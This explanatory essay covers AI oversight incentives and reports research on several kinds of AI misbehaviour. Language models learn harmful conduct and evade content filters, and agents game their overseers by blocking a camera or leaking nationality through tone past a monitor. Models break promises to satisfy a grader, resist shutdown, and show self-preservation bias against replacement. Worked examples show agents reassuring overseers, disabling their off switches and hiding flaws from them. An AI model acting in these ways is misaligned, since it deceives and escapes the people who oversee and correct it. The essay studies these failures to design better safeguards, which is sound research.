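Farquhar and colleagues call for more research on side effects of this kind. A developer could estimate the correlation by testing a random sample of messages on volunteers, but the correlation among ordinary messages may not hold for an extreme one, such as the best in a million. For example, a little warmth might make a customer trust the shop slightly more, while a great deal of it might make the customer dependent.

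An influence constraint would forbid the most influential messages directly, but it is subject to a version of the winner's curse. If the developer estimates each message's influence and rejects any whose estimate exceeds a limit, some that pass will be more influential than estimated. When more influential messages also have higher reward, the search will tend to pick these underestimated messages.

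### What training has done to language models

The clearest evidence that training can work around a safeguard comes from Williams and colleagues' 2024 experiments with simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training. In each round, they collected conversations and trained the model towards the best-rated ones and away from the worst-rated. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Models from Google's Gemma 2 family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became much more harmful.

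Williams and colleagues then tried two remedies. The first was to mix ordinary safety data into the training. This had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when that data made up three quarters of the total, but it improved the models' scores on standard safety tests. The second was to have another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model instead learned to talk users out of booking, which the filter often missed.

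The filter blocked one way of getting good ratings, and training produced another that was harder to detect. A path-specific objective should do better than a filter if the graph is right, because it removes credit for all influence through Z, including kinds that nobody would recognise. But it depends on the scoring model much as the filter depended on its judge.

MONA, the training method that gives an agent no credit for later rewards, shortens the horizon over which the agent optimises rather than cutting a causal path. In one test of MONA, an agent on a small grid has to push a box into a hole in view of a camera. The episode is supposed to end when the first box goes in, but an agent that blocks the camera can push in a second box and collect the reward twice. Farquhar and colleagues found that as the horizon lengthened, the agent first failed at the task, then did it properly, and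 then blocked the camera.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, confirmed from the original data that agents cheated 91.5% of the time after ordinary training and never after training with MONA. Heath then replaced the perfect overseer with one that had learned to predict good and bad behaviour from examples. The best agent trained this way never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under the perfect overseer. It trained for only 1,536 steps, while the original agents trained for about a million, and Heath attributes the failures to too little training. An agent that has barely learned the task hasn't tested its overseer much, so this is weak evidence that a learned overseer would prevent cheating under stronger optimisation.

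Longer training may also change what a model tries to achieve. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that targeted only capability, with no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One set of documents described an automatic grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and company leaders who want honesty, and the other set swapped these preferences. Each model then had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish a coding task.

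| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader wanted the task finished | Broke the promise when the grader wanted honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Højmark and colleagues found a similar pattern when the models could falsify a report. They also tested whether models followed the grader's supposed taste in coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 coding tests, the late version followed the grader more than the early one did, though the evidence was mixed on two of the four main tests. A separate model whose training had rewarded cheating on software tests also sided with its grader much more than the original model did.

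To an agent, a path-specific score is another grader's output. If the agent learns in training to work out what its grader rewards, it may deliberately look for messages that the scoring model overrates. The calculations for the shop would then be too optimistic, because they assume that the assistant comes across such errors by chance.

None of these studies tested a path-specific objective. The earlier tests by Farquhar and colleagues and by Sahbane and colleagues used only small games and a recommender with a single layer of 100 artificial neurons. The experiments on language models make it plausible that strong training would expose weaknesses in such an objective, but they don't show how quickly or how often this would happen.

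### Fairness rules have opponents too

An AI system that helps to make a decision might try to get around its own constraint, which a screening rule doesn't do. In the MONA paper, Farquhar and colleagues tested this by having a language model review loan applications in two steps. The model first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then made a decision using only the rewritten version. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. In the invented data, nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time.

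With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and expressed doubts about an English applicant with identical finances. The monitor almost never objected. The model scored higher than should have been possible without knowing nationality, and it did much worse when the researchers changed only the nationality on each application. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as is possible without knowing nationality, and changing the nationality made little difference.

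However, the problem came back when Farquhar and colleagues based the reward for each summary on the decision a frozen copy of the model made from it. The model being trained learned to write summaries whose tone led the frozen copy to use nationality.

The hotline could have the same problem if one AI system both wrote up each call and chose the response, because the system could gain from letting information about race leak into its write-up.

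People who know the rule can also change the facts it uses. Suppose a lender approves anyone whose savings are above a certain level, and half of each racial group qualifies. After the rule becomes public, some applicants below the level borrow from relatives long enough to pass. If 40% of them can do this in one group and 10% in the other, the approval rates become 70% and 55%. The rule still doesn't use race, but race now affects the decision through family wealth. Savings still come before each decision, as the fair-policy method requires, but they now depend on the choice of policy. The lender would have to collect new data and refit the rule, and applicants might then adapt again.

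Firms can exploit the winner's curse to pass an audit. Suppose race directly changes a firm's hiring rate by 4 percentage points, and an auditor can estimate this effect with a standard error of 2 points. If the auditor passes any firm with an estimate below 1 point, this firm has a 7% chance of passing. If the firm instead makes ten versions of its hiring rule, all equally discriminatory, and has each one checked on a fresh sample of applicants, the chance that at least one passes is about 50%. The firm can then show the regulator only a passing result.

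A regulator can prevent this by requiring firms to report every attempt, or by running its own test on the rule the firm actually uses. An assistant's developer can also run a fresh test, but may find it harder to keep the problem from arising. A firm has to choose to produce ten versions and hide nine results. But training an assistant routinely involves comparing many behaviours and reinforcing those that score highest, so it can select for the scoring model's mistakes even if nobody intends it to.

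## Does the comparison hold for shutdown decisions?

An overseer's decision to stop an agent is also a human state that the agent can influence. Let Z be 1 if the overseer decides to stop the agent and 0 if not, and suppose the agent earns nothing once it stops. It can work openly, or it can reassure the overseer first:

| Action | Pay if it keeps running | Chance of a stop | Real average reward | Path-specific score |
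|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work openly | 10 | 40% | 6 | 6 |
| Reassure the overseer first | 9 | 5% | 8.55 | 5.4 |

An ordinary agent reassures the overseer because the lower risk of a stop outweighs the 1 unit of reward it gives up. A path-specific agent scores both actions as if the overseer were responding to the reference action, here open work. This fixes the chance of a stop at 40% for both actions, so open work scores 6 and reassurance scores 5.4. The choice of reference matters less here than it did for preferences, because open work also scores higher at any other fixed chance of a stop below 100%.

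*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) examines a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley that generalizes the ordinary agent's problem. Thornley's agent can leave a shutdown button alone or make a press more or less likely. It will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and it will try to cause a press if it prefers what follows. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent cares only about the results and not about whether it interfered with the button. Thorstad notes that some natural replies to Thornley reject this assumption. A path-specific objective can keep the assumption, because the agent is trained as if nothing it did could change the chance of a press.

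### Paying the agent for a stop

An older proposal, utility indifference, compensates the agent if the overseer stops it by giving it the reward it would have expected from continuing. Stuart Armstrong suggested it in 2010, and *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) analyses it. With this compensation, working openly is worth 10 whether or not the overseer stops the agent, and reassuring the overseer is worth 9, so the agent works openly.

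Under utility indifference, the agent plans as if a stop could never happen. Suppose it can give up 1 unit of reward to keep notes that would let someone else finish the job, and the designer values those notes at 4 if the agent stops. With the chance of a stop held at 40%, keeping notes scores 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 4 = 7, while keeping none scores 0.6 × 10 = 6. Under utility indifference, keeping notes scores 9 and keeping none scores 10, so the agent keeps none. For the same reason, it may hand work to another system that the overseer can't stop. Taylor's 2016 rule, which Carey and Everitt call causal indifference and treat as a path-specific objective, avoids this by giving fixed weights to a world with a stop and a world without one.

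Utility indifference doesn't always remove the incentive to influence the overseer's request, although Carey and Everitt credit both methods with doing so. The agent maximises its average score across the cases in which it keeps running, and it may be able to change which cases those are. Suppose half its jobs score 12 and half score 8, and by giving up 0.5 per job it can get the overseer to stop only the jobs that score 8. It will do so, because its average across the remaining jobs rises from 10 to 11.5. A path-specific agent gains nothing by doing this, because its score uses the decisions the overseer would have made anyway.

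### The request and the switch

Carey and Everitt distinguish the overseer's request from what happens after it. In their main example, a chatbot rewarded for keeping people talking could persuade a user not to close it, or it could open a new window after the user does. Holding Z at its reference value removes the chatbot's gain from persuading the user but not its gain from opening a new window.

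Suppose our agent can earn 9.5 by disabling its off switch. The overseer still decides to stop it 40% of the time, but the decision has no effect, so disabling the switch scores higher than open work.

The developer could also include the actual stop in Z. Disabling the switch would then score only 0.6 × 9.5 = 5.7, so the agent would leave it alone. But the agent would have no reason to keep the switch working. If rewriting its own software yielded 11 and broke the switch as a side effect, that would score 0.6 × 11 = 6.6, and the agent would go ahead.

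A better remedy is to hold only the decision fixed and penalise the agent for continuing to run after a request to stop. If the penalty is 20 and replaces any reward, disabling the switch scores 0.6 × 9.5 − 0.4 × 20 = −2.3, and the rewrite scores −1.4. The agent now has a reason to keep the switch working, and it still gains nothing by discouraging the request. But the developer's model must include the switch and everything that could break it. If, in the model, a request always stops the agent, the rewrite scores 6.6 again.

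The penalty doesn't give the agent a reason to keep the overseer informed. Suppose the agent notices a flaw in its plan, and reporting it would raise the chance of a stop from 40% to 90%. Completing the plan is worth 10 without a report and 9.5 with one, and a stopped plan is worth 0. With the chance held at 40%, reporting scores 5.7 and silence scores 6, so the agent stays silent. Making a full report the reference action doesn't help. Both scores then use the 90% chance, as if the overseer had read the report, but silence still scores higher, 1 to 0.95, so the overseer never receives it.

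The agent also gets no credit for correcting an overseer who mistakenly wants to shut it down, because an honest explanation works by changing the overseer's decision, just as false reassurance does.

### When a shutdown is safe

Carey and Everitt give three conditions for what they call shutdown instructability. It is a version of corrigibility, which Nate Soares and colleagues proposed in 2015 as a name for accepting correction without manipulating the people who give it. The conditions use a measure of how well things go for the human, with 0 as a neutral level:

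- **Obedience:** if the overseer requests a stop, the agent and any agents it has created are certain to stop. This must hold even in situations where the overseer would not normally make the request.
- **Vigilance:** the overseer requests a stop whenever the information they have implies that stopping would be better than continuing.
- **Caution:** stopping the agent would leave the human, on average, at or above the neutral level.

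Vigilance, obedience and caution together guarantee that the agent does no harm on average. Whenever stopping would be better, a vigilant overseer requests it and an obedient agent complies. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as stopping. The human therefore does at least as well as with an agent that always stops, and caution ensures that the average outcome with such an agent is 0 or above. Without caution, an agent could make itself indispensable, for example by taking charge of an electricity network so that switching the agent off would be a disaster. A vigilant overseer would then have no reason to request a stop.

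These conditions describe what the agent and overseer actually do, so they resemble an influence constraint more than a path-specific objective. Carey and Everitt prove that causal indifference can satisfy them if an obedient policy exists and the indifferent agent's best policies already ensure vigilance and caution. The second requirement serves the same purpose as Farquhar and colleagues' stability assumption about preferences.

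The comparison can easily fail. In one of Carey and Everitt's examples, manipulating the overseer earns the agent a little extra reward directly, apart from any effect on the shutdown request. Agents trained with either utility indifference or causal indifference manipulate the overseer, who then sometimes fails to request a shutdown that the human needs. On average, the human does worse than with an agent that always shuts down.

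Carey and Everitt therefore propose maximising reward with the three conditions as explicit constraints. They acknowledge that checking vigilance and caution requires knowing what is good for the human, and that a developer who knew this could train the agent to pursue it directly. They suggest approximations, such as having AI advisers debate a plan in front of the overseer or favouring easily reversed actions. Even the exact conditions would allow some manipulation. For example, an agent could cure cancer and also manipulate people into giving it more computing power, as long as the overall result was good.

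### Patients who leave and patients who die

The comparison with HIV treatment is weaker for shutdown than for preferences. A patient who skips pills still has a CD4 count a year later, whereas an agent that has been shut down takes no more actions and earns no more reward. A patient who leaves treatment or dies is a closer comparison.

Park, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating and Learning Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Truncation by Death*, record dropout and death separately. Researchers can use similar patients who stayed in a study to try to estimate the health of someone who dropped out, but someone who has died has no later organ function to estimate. Statisticians call this problem truncation by death. In one large intensive-care database, about 15% of the sepsis patients died before doctors could measure the final outcome at 48 hours.

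Comparing only the survivors of each treatment can mislead, because the treatment affects who survives. A drug that kills the sickest patients may raise the average health of the survivors, just as the agent raised its average pay by getting the overseer to stop the worst-paid jobs. The usual solution is to compare treatments among "always-survivors", the people who would live under any of them.

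Records don't show which patients are always-survivors, meaning those who would survive with or without treatment. Suppose 60% of patients survive without a treatment and 80% survive with it, half of the treated survivors recover fully, and the treatment never kills anyone. Out of 100 treated patients, 60 are then always-survivors, the treatment saves another 20, and 40 recover fully. Between 0 and 20 of those recoveries are among the patients the treatment saved, so between 20 and 40 of the 60 always-survivors recover, a rate of 33% to 67%. Huang and Jiang (2026), in *Policy evaluation and learning with partially identified utility under truncation by death*, use ranges like this to choose treatment policies. They also point out that a policy can give always-survivors good outcomes while causing deaths among other patients, so they require its survival rate to be at least as high as that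 of a benchmark policy.

### What a stopped agent earns

A designer can choose the reward an agent gets after it is stopped, whereas doctors can't define a dead patient's organ function. In the example this reward was 0, which gave the ordinary agent a reason to avoid being stopped. If it were 12, the agent would gain by alarming the overseer into stopping it. A path-specific score avoids both problems because it holds the chance of a stop at 40%, so the reward adds the same amount to every action's score and can't affect the choice.

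The designer still has to decide what to do when the real run and the reference run end at different times. If the overseer stops the agent in the real run but would not have done so under a′, the score includes work the agent never did, so the designer has to simulate that work. If the reference run ends first, the overseer makes no further decisions in it, so later values of Z don't exist. The designer can count the agent as stopped from then on. But users' preferences keep changing after a shutdown, and the designer has to predict them.

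A designer could copy the always-survivor method and score the agent only in cases where the overseer would let it continue no matter what it did. This removes the incentive to avoid a stop, but the agent again has no reason to prepare for one. And if at least one available action would always provoke a stop, there are no such cases.

Huang and Jiang's survival requirement is more useful if the designer reverses it, so that the agent may not lower the real chance of a stop below its level under the reference action. This forbids reassuring the overseer, which lowers the chance from 40% to 5%. But an agent could keep the overall rate at 40% by letting the overseer stop harmless jobs and reassuring the overseer about dangerous ones. To prevent this, the designer needs something like vigilance, which concerns whether the overseer stops the right jobs.

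### Language models facing shutdown

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a 2025 experiment that tested whether language models resist a shutdown that would interrupt their work. Gemini 2.5 Pro worked through maths problems, using a command to request each new one. The third problem came with a warning that the next request would shut the model down before it had submitted its answers. The researchers counted the model as complying only if it made that request immediately, and ran each version of the experiment 1,000 times.

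| Instructions | Complied immediately |
|---|---|
| No mention of shutdown | 7% |
| Allow a shutdown if one comes | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |

The model still complied every time, both when the researchers added that a newer model would replace it and when the shutdown came after it had submitted its answers. Google DeepMind's researchers conclude that it was trying to finish its task and had unclear instructions, rather than trying to survive. One commenter replied that resisting shutdown to finish a task is the behaviour people worry about, and that developers can't write an instruction against every version of it.

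On either view, the model resisted because stopping would have kept it from finishing the task, and a path-specific objective is meant to remove that kind of incentive. But the researchers changed only the instructions and the timing of the shutdown, so the experiment bears on whether a remedy is needed but doesn't test this one. Many of the failures were also mild, such as trying to submit answers early, and the model often treated the warning as possibly part of the puzzle.

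Clear instructions don't always work so well. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 23 models whether to replace an AI system with a slightly better one. Each model judged 1,000 cases twice, once as the system facing replacement and once as its successor. Most models sided with their assigned system both times in more than 40% of cases, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in only 3.5%. For one version of Alibaba's Qwen3, an instruction to accept replacement cut the rate from 76.6% to 32.1%. Some of this may be role-play, since the researchers assigned the models their roles.
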